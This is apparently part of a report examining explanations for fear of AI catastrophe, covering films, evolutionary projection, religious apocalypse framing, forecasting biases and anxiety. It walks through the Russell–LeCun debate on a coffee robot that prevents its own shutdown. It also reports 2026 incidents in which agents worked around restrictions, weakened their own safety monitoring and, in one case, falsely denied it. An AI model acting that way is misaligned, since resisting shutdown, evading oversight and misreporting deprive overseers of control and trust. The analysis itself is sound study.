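Newer surveys use different questions, so they can't show exactly how these ratings have changed. In Anthropic's survey from late 2025, far more Americans worried about job losses than about a rogue AI destroying civilization. The gap between experts and the public may not be stable, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than the public did.

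## Fear of AI as a product of films and of human rivalry

People who call fear of extinction a distraction often also explain where the fear comes from. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that worry about robots taking over the world distracts people from likelier dangers, such as AI weapons and lost jobs. They traced the worry to human evolution, arguing that we expect an intelligent machine to seek power over us because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain power over one another.

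Their title refers to a simpler theory, that people fear AI because of films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. The two theories complement each other, because films may make machines frightening by giving them the motives of human rivals. But either could be true without the other, and most of the evidence concerns films.

### Treating a film as a precedent

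In 2017 LeCun complained that the press used to illustrate every article about AI with a picture of the Terminator, though he was seeing fewer of them by then, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with LeCun about almost everything else in this report, similarly complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

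People who generalize from fictional evidence treat a film as a precedent even though they know it is fiction. Audiences didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day the nuclear war starts in the *Terminator* films. But when someone else says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask, "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if that war had really happened on another planet. The film comes to mind easily, as in the availability heuristic, and it also acts as an anchor for their judgments.

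Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people smarter, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had the most advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the man he was arguing about was fictional.

A story is a poor forecast even when its author is thoughtful. A forecaster can put 30% on one outcome and 20% on another, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details, and each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. A story also has to entertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, suggests that this is why films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, even though that may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.

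Films could make people too worried, because they make a machine uprising easy to imagine, or too calm, because humanity usually wins. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky lists films "where the world ends up being saved" as one possible reason people do so little about threats to humanity. Someone who pictures a long war against robots may also assume that people would at least have time to fight back.

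Sceptics of AI risk also use fiction. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the real world gets in the way of digital apocalypses. One of his examples was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. Pinker may have been joking, but films are no better as evidence that people could switch off a dangerous AI than as evidence that they couldn't.

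### Do films make people afraid?

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It is harder to find out whether the films changed anyone's mind about AI.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some saw pictures of a Terminator robot, Skynet's logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw real household robots, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, or no pictures. Participants also read a statement that AI could improve lives, a statement that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. They then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a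 score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

The pictures of film villains made no clear difference by themselves, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the villains and read the warning to 2.70 among people who saw Siri and Alexa and read about the benefits, a gap of only about half a point. However, a picture is much weaker than a two-hour film, and most participants had probably seen such films already, so a reminder may have added little.

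*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey to look at how much science fiction people watched. Asked what first came to mind when they thought of AI, 11% of people mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, and no less likely to support it.

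Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict how their support for AI had changed. But it tended to go with a loss of support among people who talked more about technology with friends and family, and with a gain among those who followed technology news more, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time.

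Other research doesn't show a simple effect either. In preliminary results from 2010, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reported that people who had seen more films about robots liked robots more. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs. People who like robots may choose to watch films about them, so these correlations can't show what effect the films had. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

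Frightening language may also matter less than people think. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons stayed the same whether or not the survey called them "killer robots". Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label.

Some people blame films for their own fear of AI. One person interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said, "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this." In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), a survey of 151 Indian students, 67.5% called science fiction films a primary influence on their views. But they could be mistaken, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which irrelevant information changed people's answers, and they typically denied that it had.

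None of these studies measured whether films change how likely people think extinction is. Old films also can't easily explain recent changes in opinion. For example, YouGov found that concern rose among liberals but not conservatives, although both groups had been able to watch *The Terminator* for about 40 years.

### A drive that came from evolution

The theory about human rivalry is more ambitious, because it is meant to explain the fear and also to show that it is mistaken. Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue roughly as follows. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Human intelligence evolved through competitive natural selection, so it comes with desires to beat rivals and gather resources. Because intelligence and power went together in our history, we assume they always do. But engineers design AI systems, which never had to compete for survival,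 so these systems need not have such desires. Even a superintelligent machine would then have no reason to want to rule us.

Pinker compares the fear to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

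Zador and LeCun support the argument with examples from other animals. Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Males of both species do fight over mates, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. If humans had evolved from elephants, they write, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead.

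The animals are good evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others, but they are not evidence about why people fear AI. A researcher could test that part of the theory by asking whether people who care a lot about status and power are more likely to expect machines to seek them. Neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun report such a test.

Even if people project their rivalries onto machines, the argument rules out only one reason a machine might take control, and there might be others.

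### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI could have a reason to prevent people from switching it off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. His argument is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to keep running and to gain resources.

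Russell put this to LeCun in 2019 when LeCun posted his article online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the human first. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 5% chance of switching the robot off, the robot gets an average of 0.95 points by leaving the button alone and 1 point by pressing it. Because only coffee earns points, pressing the button is the better choice even if the chance of being switched off is one in a million.

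LeCun objected to that last condition, because engineers could make other things count, for example by taking points away for pressing the button. If the penalty is *c* points and the chance of being switched off is *p*, pressing is worth 1 − *c* points and not pressing is worth 1 − *p*. The robot then gains by pressing only if *p* is larger than *c*, which is impossible if the penalty is 1 point or more. LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards of this kind. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that nobody would be stupid enough to build them. Pinker had similarly objected the year before that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would hardly put it in charge of the universe without testing it.

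Russell replied that people already give powerful systems the wrong goals. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to choose what people saw by maximizing clicks but had stopped several years earlier. Russell took this as proof, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them, as engineers had done with early jetliners that lost their wings.

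Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many exceptions to write each one into a goal. A penalty for pressing the button, for example, wouldn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but some goals are never completed. Elliot Olds, who had started the argument, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. As a last safeguard, LeCun proposed building a second machine designed only to stop the first. He expected the second machine to win if it had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, understood Russell's worry to be that the second machine could also have the wrong goals, and would be armed.

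Zador accepted that disabling the human solves Russell's problem, but thought it as unnatural as solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He suggested that people focus on this solution because killing is one of the main solutions humans turn to. This version of the projection argument is better than the original because it applies even to a machine with no desire for power. Someone might understand that the robot's only goal is to deliver coffee and still imagine it using violence as a primate would. Russell's model doesn't refute this argument, because it gives the robot only one way to protect itself.

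But one of Zador's examples of a gentler solution was a robot that puts an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that people are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Such a robot would mean a loss of control even if nobody got hurt.

Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people can give AI the right goals, and how certain they need to be. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's existence.

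By this point the worriers' primate ancestry no longer mattered, because the calculation about the coffee robot gives the same result whether the person doing it is calm, aggressive or fond of science fiction. Its relevance depends on whether real AI systems behave like the robot in the model, and in 2019 LeCun could say that they did not. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task with no way to deviate from it. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels".

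### What the agents did in 2026

By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own, and some got past obstacles in ways their developers hadn't intended. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

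Later that month OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

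Over-persistence is benign in the sense that the agent is only trying to finish its job, but the coffee robot is also only trying to finish its job. If OpenAI's suggestion is right, these cases are evidence that a machine can interfere with human control without any drive to dominate. In 2018 Pinker noted that no AI program had yet made a move towards "taking over the lab". An agent that weakens the lab's monitoring has not done that, but it has made the lab a little harder to control, for reasons that ancestral rivalry can't explain.

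The incidents also count against LeCun's claim that only very stupid designers would leave out the brakes. These developers had put restrictions in place, and the agents got past them. But LeCun also expected designers to correct mistakes as they came up, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of this shows that the agents were trying to keep themselves running or to gain power, which is the part of instrumental convergence that matters most for extinction. An agent that works around a restriction to finish a task is doing what Russell's argument predicts, but there are less worrying explanations. It may have misunderstood its instructions, or its training may have rewarded finished tasks so consistently that it learned to keep going without working out that the restriction was an obstacle. Persistence doesn't explain the false denial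 very well, though language models also make false statements by mistake.

It is also hard to tell from such reports how common the behaviour is. To work out a rate, we would need to know how many times agents stopped at a restriction and how many times they didn't. Even a very low rate might not end the argument. If agents respected their restrictions 99.9% of the time, LeCun could call the exceptions ordinary engineering faults, while Russell could say that rate isn't nearly good enough for a machine more capable than people.

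Language models raise another difficulty for the evolutionary argument. They didn't evolve, but they learn from text written by people, who did. That text is full of ambition, rivalry and stories about machines that rebel. A model might therefore pick up something like a human drive for power by imitation, and a person who worried about that would not simply be projecting.

LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee suggests a way to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could give an agent a task that a restriction makes harder, then change the task so that getting past the restriction no longer helps. An agent that was only pursuing its task should then leave the restriction alone. An agent that had learned to seek power might keep trying to get past it, but so might one that had learned to push past every obstacle. To distinguish between these two, the researchers would also have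 to include restrictions that give the agent no extra power when it gets past them.

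## Fear of AI as a form of end-of-the-world belief

In 2019, LeCun compared Russell and the others to theologians arguing about the sex of angels, but he meant only that they were wasting their time. Other critics take the comparison further and think that people who expect AI to destroy humanity have adopted an old religious story about the imminent end of the world, with a machine in place of God.

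### A machine in God's place

In a 2008 article called "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared books about AI to religious accounts of the end of the world. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that technology would free human minds from their dying bodies. Early Christians expected God to overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect world and raise the righteous in new bodies. Geraci found similar promises in the books about AI, with evolution or technological progress taking the place of God. An essay from the Social Science Research Council that cites the article points out that in such stories about AI, as in many Jewish and Christian accounts of the end, a period of upheaval comes before the paradise.

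Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, though. If AI kills everyone, nobody reaches the perfect world that the early Christians looked forward to. Yudkowsky's view does include a possible paradise. In a 2025 essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel reports that Yudkowsky still considers superintelligence desirable in principle, because it could help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun dies. But he is almost certain that it would kill us.

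Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a web conference talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, called belief in superintelligence a religion. In his description, the imagined AI is all-powerful, all-knowing and either kind or a devil, while its believers feel that they must act now and need money. Cegłowski listed four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. It could repair their bodies, copy their brains into a computer, rebuild the dead from other people's memories or, if we already live in a simulation, persuade whoever runs it to restore a backup. He concluded that the arguments are hard to dislodge because they appeal to religious instincts, and that even committed atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith by imagining that people will build God.

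Cegłowski recommended judging strange claims from the outside as well as the inside. Suppose people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you ask for their reasons, and after an hour you might be unable to refute them. The outside view is to notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and to decide that they belong to a cult. He thought people worried about AI looked bad from the outside, even to someone persuaded by their arguments.

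The outside view is useful for someone who is easily talked into things, as Cegłowski said he was, but it would have failed badly in 1945. The physicists at Los Alamos also lived in a remote compound, and they believed that two handfuls of a metal never before found on Earth could destroy a city. A visitor who judged that belief by their way of life would have wrongly dismissed it.

Besides taking the outside view, Cegłowski made arguments about AI itself. He argued that great intelligence may give little power over others, since Einstein couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also argued that the AI of 2016 worked because developers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left a machine nothing in itself to keep improving. Unlike a resemblance to a cult, these arguments can become stronger or weaker as AI changes. For example, the September 2026 statement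 by OpenAI's chief scientist about AI that improves itself was evidence against Cegłowski's point about the networks.

Samuel makes a milder comparison and, despite her title, applies it to both sides. Reading Yudkowsky and Soares and then the people who consider AI a normal technology reminded her of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit but never as both at once. She concluded that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, ways of reading the evidence, methods of prediction and values all support one another. That coherence makes a faulty assumption hard to spot. She advises examining the parts of each worldview separately, which leaves open the possibility that one of the two could be right.

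### Which story is it descended from?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about the history of industry, doubts that the fear of AI is religious in origin. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), he says that Christian movements awaiting the Last Judgment only "rhyme" with fears of technology. The movements had remarkably similar psychological effects on believers, he says, but those believers expected Christ to turn the world into a permanent utopia, not machines to destroy it.

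He also finds that such fears became popular only after the First World War, rather than with the rise of industry. By then people had seen what machine guns could do and reasoned that the next weapons would be worse. Trains and electric light had been changing daily life in cities since the 1860s, but the public had shown no sign of expecting technology to end civilisation. Intellectuals did worry that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but hardly anyone else cared.

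Evan Zimmerman's "Technological Determinism and Human Freedom" (Palladium, 2026) traces fear of AI back thousands of years. Zimmerman's examples include Icarus, whose wax wings melted, and the Golem of Jewish legend, a being made of mud that escapes its maker's control. These stories involve the loss of control that people fear from AI, but they are mostly about disaster for an inventor or a city, not the end of humanity. Zimmerman and Landau-Taylor may therefore each be right about a different part of the fear.

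Fear of AI could have come from Christian prophecy, Greek myth or the trenches of 1914, so its resemblance to one of them is weak evidence of where it came from, and even weaker evidence that it is mistaken. Temperature records show that the planet is warming, yet scholars have also described climate change as a secular story about the end of the world, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of religion and attitudes to climate change.

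### What Americans believe about the end

If fear of AI has taken the place of religious belief about the end, surveys of the religious and the nonreligious might show it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, questioned 1,409 American adults, who included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They had developed their questionnaire in six smaller studies with 2,079 people. It measures five things:

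- how soon a person thinks the world will end
- how far humans will cause the end
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person feels they have over it
- whether the end will be good or bad

Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed thought the world would end within their lifetime, but they may not all have meant human extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Billet says some people take "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others think of the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or a comet destroying the planet. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a slight majority thought humanity would not go extinct, and most of the others put extinction at least 500 years away.

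Each participant then read about one randomly assigned type of global risk. The technological type included unregulated AI, and the others were economic, environmental, geopolitical and societal. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm they could tolerate from it. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

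Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were readier to support extreme measures. Those who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

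The survey can't show which belief came first. Someone who has concluded that unregulated AI is extremely dangerous has an obvious reason to say that humans may soon end the world. Her opinion of AI would then explain her belief about the end, rather than the reverse.

Participants with no religion thought the end was less near than the religious groups did, and they didn't see it as a good thing. This counts against a simple version of the claim that AI doom replaces religion. If nonreligious people still needed an apocalypse and found one in AI or the climate, we would expect them to think the end about as near as believers do. But Cegłowski was talking about a small group in the technology industry, who would barely affect an average for all nonreligious Americans. A better test would compare two groups of nonreligious people, those who grew up with prophecies of the end and later stopped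 believing them and those who never heard any, to see whether the first group is more afraid of AI.

People who campaign against superintelligence also have little in common with those who leave the end to God. They think humans would cause the disaster, and they want governments to take drastic action to stop it. *Apocalypse now?*, a survey study from the University of California, Irvine, found that Americans who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions. Those respondents sound much more like the campaigners. Still, religious belief doesn't always make people passive. Petrova notes that some past doomsday movements started revolutions. In the survey, people who thought the end would be good were more supportive of extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers.

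The idea that belief in AI doom offers the comforts of faith has another problem. In a study described by PsyPost, the psychologist Uri Lifshin and his colleagues found that people who believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to end-of-the-world scenarios. Lifshin's explanation is that the end threatens them less because they expect to live on. Someone who thinks that AI will kill everyone and that death is final doesn't have that comfort. The wish to escape death could more easily explain belief in Kurzweil's prediction that technology will let people live indefinitely than belief in Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will kill everyone.

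### Just in time to live forever

Hopes like Kurzweil's led to one psychological explanation that researchers could test with numbers. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, which is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive on the latest date when they could still be alive to benefit from it. He named it after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau.

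AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes the law's origin. Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. The two matched every time. But Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody had kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested the law on predictions of AI with roughly human abilities. They used a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 said when such AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. For 55 of them it was possible to estimate how long the forecaster would live, so Armstrong and Sotala could calculate

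gap = predicted year of AI − expected year of the forecaster's death.

Under the Maes–Garreau law, most predictions should place AI close to the year the forecaster expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, were within five years of that year. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of it, about 17% would have fallen that close by chance. In an earlier, rougher count, Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80 and found that 31 predictions placed AI before the forecaster's death and 34 after it.

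AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, later checked the law in a different way. If the law were true, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old in about 10. As its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains, AI Impacts first removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect match with the law and 0 would be no relationship. With so few predictions, the test could have missed a weak tendency, but not the neat match that Maes reported.

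Sotala worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had commissioned the database and where Yudkowsky also works. But the data were public, so outsiders could check the results, and they found a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that a well-known result from the same paper, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The test of the Maes–Garreau law didn't use that column.

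So the law fails for human-level AI, and AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking isn't a strong influence on such forecasts. The law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which could save a person from death much more directly. It was never a good explanation for predictions of doom, because nobody gains years of life from a machine that kills everyone. A forecaster who wanted to live would push that date as far away as possible. A person might instead want the end to come soon to feel that they live at the most important moment in history, but that is a different theory and would need its own test.

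Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an older joke that AI is always about 20 years away. About a third of the predictions they had classed as expert said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. That range could suit forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. After Grace found the error, Armstrong sorted the forecasters again. AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by people working on general AI, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people outside AI and futurism.

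People who make public predictions may not be typical either. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later on average, though only around half of them differed clearly. People with something exciting to say are more likely to say it in public, so anyone who follows the news will probably hear earlier dates than most researchers would give.

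Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. But the median date in the original data was 2030, so about half of the forecasts can't have failed yet. Even a habitual forecast of "in 20 years" will be correct if someone makes it 20 years before the event.

### Counting the false alarms

Many sceptics give more weight to the numerous failed predictions of the end of the world than to any theory about the people who made them. Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay has the most useful list for AI, because it leaves out religious prophecies and covers only popular fears about technology. The table summarizes his main cases.

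| Feared cause | When the fear spread | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with ever more powerful weapons | After 1918 | The end of civilisation | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people |
| "Cobalt bombs" designed to spread radiation | From 1950 | The end of all life | Nobody built one |
| Nuclear winter, in which soot blocks the sun | 1980s | Famine that kills billions, perhaps everyone | No nuclear war took place |
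| Overpopulation | From 1968 | Mass starvation in the 1970s | Food became more abundant |
| Pollution and exhausted resources | From 1972 | A poisoned world without raw materials | Wealthy countries cut pollution, and materials became more abundant |
| Global warming | From the late 1980s | A planet too hot for human life | Warming has not made the planet uninhabitable |

Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence in each case. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the vivid version without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

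He thinks AI fits this sequence, and that the weak step is from "possible" to "soon". But he says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern. Fear of AI reached the general public after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so his theory implies that most people will have gradually abandoned it by about 2050.

The six cases are not equally good examples of false alarms. Decades without a nuclear war don't disprove a scientist's claim that one would starve billions of people. To challenge the theory of nuclear winter, Landau-Taylor has to use evidence about smoke, such as a cloud from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted. The alarm about pollution may have been useful even if its forecast was poor. The rivers are cleaner partly because governments made factories filter their waste, and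 governments may have done so because of the alarm.

This leaves three clearer failures. The great war that people feared in the 1930s came, with the bombing of cities they had foreseen, but civilisation survived it. The famines that were supposed to bring collapse in the 1970s never came, and industry didn't run out of metals. The prediction about superintelligence is more like the one about nuclear winter because it is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if someone builds superintelligence. Nobody can prove them wrong until someone does, which helps them in an argument but doesn't make them wrong.

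How much the record should reassure us depends heavily on which cases we count. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be a success as

(successes so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2).

If "success" means that a predicted apocalypse happens, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1 in 5 chance of coming true after three failures out of three, and 1 in 8 after six out of six. Adding a hundred failed religious prophecies to those six lowers the chance to 1 in 108, or just under 1%. The rule treats all the cases as alike, but people disagree about whether they are. A prophecy based on the Book of Revelation probably has little bearing on AI, whereas a warning from scientists about their own invention may have more. Widening the category instead to all warnings that a new technology would do great damage would add some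 that came true, such as the warnings about bombing.

### Why nobody remembers a true alarm

Since nobody survives an extinction to record it, a list of past extinction warnings can contain only false alarms.

Suppose there are many planets like ours, and people on each hear six separate warnings of extinction. Each warning has a 10% chance of coming true on half the planets and a 0.1% chance on the other half. About 53% of the dangerous planets survive all six (0.9^6), as do more than 99% of the safe ones. On every surviving planet, all six warnings were false alarms. A sceptic on a dangerous planet could therefore accurately cite the same record of failed warnings as a sceptic on a safe one.

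Philosophers disagree about whether people on such a planet should treat their survival as evidence that it is safe. Even if they should, the evidence is weak, because survival is less than twice as likely on a safe planet as on a dangerous one. Someone who started out undecided should end up only about 65% confident that their planet is safe.

This argument doesn't excuse the other failed predictions. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, survivors would have written about it, so the absence of such a famine counts against the forecasters. Survivors can also look for disasters that killed many people but not everyone. If wars capable of killing everyone were common, we would expect history to contain many that killed half of everyone. Landau-Taylor points out that the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets, killed about as large a share of Europeans as the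 Second World War did. That is some reassurance about war, but there is no similar record for machines more capable than people.

Cegłowski opened his talk with a case in which experts took the possibility of extinction seriously and settled the question by calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the heat could make nitrogen atoms in the air fuse and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski told his audience that they knew the physicists were right because they were all attending the conference, but no audience could ever have learned that the physicists were wrong. A better reason to trust the calculation, which Cegłowski also gave, is that the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody yet knows any laws that would allow a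 similar calculation for a superintelligent machine.

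## Fear of AI as a symptom of anxiety or trauma

Another explanation traces the fear of AI to the frightened person's own life, rather than to stories that whole societies share, as comparisons with religion do. One of its advocates, Valentine (Michael "Valentine" Smith), used to have this fear himself. In 2011 he joined the community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where many people worry about AI. In 2012 he helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. He left in 2018, and he writes on his profile page that two years later he realized he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

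### Numbing a pain by thinking about AI

In a 2022 post on LessWrong, Valentine argued that thinking hard about AI can work like an addiction, and he offered readers a way out. An addiction, he wrote, starts with a feeling someone can't bear, such as a sense of inadequacy. Alcohol numbs the feeling but leaves its cause in place, so the feeling returns and the person drinks again. In his view, thinking about AI can likewise draw people's attention away from what they feel in their bodies, and the problem is so big that they never run out of things to think about. And because their dread seems to them to come from AI, he argued, they don't look for its real source.

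He remembered the experience as often thrilling. Even how to deal with the rubbish at a workshop seemed to affect whether humanity would survive the coming decades. At other times he collapsed in despair.

Valentine also described a racing heart and quick breathing while reading about AI as a warning sign. These reactions prepare the body to fight or run within the next few minutes, but someone reading at a desk has nothing to fight or run from, so Valentine called the reaction a hallucination. He advised people who react this way to pause, notice their bodies and gradually face the pain underneath, perhaps with the help of a trauma therapist's videos. He thought that people who tried to solve the problem of AI first would make it worse.

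In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he suggested that many very clever people might carry this pain from infancy, for example because nobody held them when they cried. A young baby has no idea of a mother or of time, so it can't remember the experience as something that happened. Instead, the pain affects how the whole world seems. The adult still wants comfort but can ask for it only by describing the world as horrifying. When friends agree that it is, the adult feels heard but not comforted, so describes it as even worse. A group of such people could keep making one another more desperate.

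A friend of Valentine's compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats. When his parents were young, people told them the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and each later warning sounded to them like the same one again. His father thought people were projecting their fear of their own deaths onto the world.

Valentine didn't deny in either post that AI could be dangerous. He wrote in 2022 that the arguments might be "perfectly correct", and in 2025 that he wasn't sure his theory applied to LessWrong at all. Replying to a critic, he put the chance that the whole worry is projection close to zero. He claimed that frightened people can't see the real problem clearly. He also thought fear was a poor strategy against even a real danger if it was slow. Alarm helps people escape a burning house, but it only exhausts them if the house is sinking into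 quicksand over several decades.

### Readers who did and didn't recognize themselves

Some readers of the 2022 post said it described them well. One wrote that the advice would once have been tremendously good for them, but that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Fear can't have been the only reason for this person's belief, since the belief outlasted the fear. Other readers had never felt anything like what Valentine described and also expected AI to wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, likewise writes that he decided at about nine not to become the dramatic version of himself that a clichéd author would invent.

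People can be wrong about their own motives, and Valentine's theory concerns a pain they have learned not to notice. But his main evidence was also introspection, and several readers accused him of assuming everybody else's mind worked like his.

They also complained that no objection could count against the theory. Valentine had written that the need to hear what to do about the real AI problem was a product of the addiction, so by his account a reader who pressed him on it was showing a symptom. One commenter pointed out that you could say the same to a Boston Red Sox fan, who also suffers over events he can't control and would object if you told him to stop caring. By 2025 Valentine had accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that his theory might be hard to disprove if it was wrong, and that people confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore the theory as a "hard-to-falsify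 distraction".

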